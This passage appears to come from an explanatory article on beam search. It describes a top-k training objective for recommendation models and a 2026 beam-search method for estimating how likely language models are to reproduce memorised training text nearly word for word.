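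Yang and colleagues changed the training instead of the search. If a token is not among the k most probable next tokens after its prefix, k other extensions of that prefix rank above it, and a beam of width k must drop it. This caused over 70% of the cases in which beam search lost the correct title. They added a term to the training objective that pushes every token of the correct title into the top k. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the title survives, because extensions of other prefixes can still displace it, but checking it takes almost no extra computing time. Running a full beam search during training, as Wiseman and Rush had done for translation, would have made training about 4.5 times slower. On four datasets, the new method improved recommendations by an average of 12.5% over the best existing training methods.

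Another recent use is to measure how much of its training text a model can reproduce, which matters for privacy and copyright. The standard test is to give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether greedy search continues it word for word. A better measure is the probability that sampling produces the original continuation, which takes only one run of the network to compute. But this leaves out copies that differ in a few tokens, and there are too many of them to score. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than 10¹² variants with at most two tokens replaced.

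If the near copies have a total probability of 0.001, estimating it reliably by sampling takes about 100,000 samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a beam of width 20, which takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. At each step, the search considers only the 40 most probable next tokens, as top-k sampling with k = 40 would. It returns up to 800 continuations with their exact probabilities, and adding up those of the near copies gives a lower bound on the total. If the search misses some near copies, the bound is lower but still valid.

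The method works because the model gives a memorised passage and its close variants more probability than it gives an ordinary translation, enough to keep them in the beam at every step. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 model with 13 billion parameters reproduced the exact text with probability 0.143. Greedy search instead returned a near copy with probability 0.148. With another near copy included, the three versions had a total probability of 0.358. In a sample of Wikipedia text, Cooper and colleagues found that the language model OLMo 2 could reproduce 2.57% of passages nearly word for word with a probability of at least 0.001, compared with 1.42% when they counted only exact copies.
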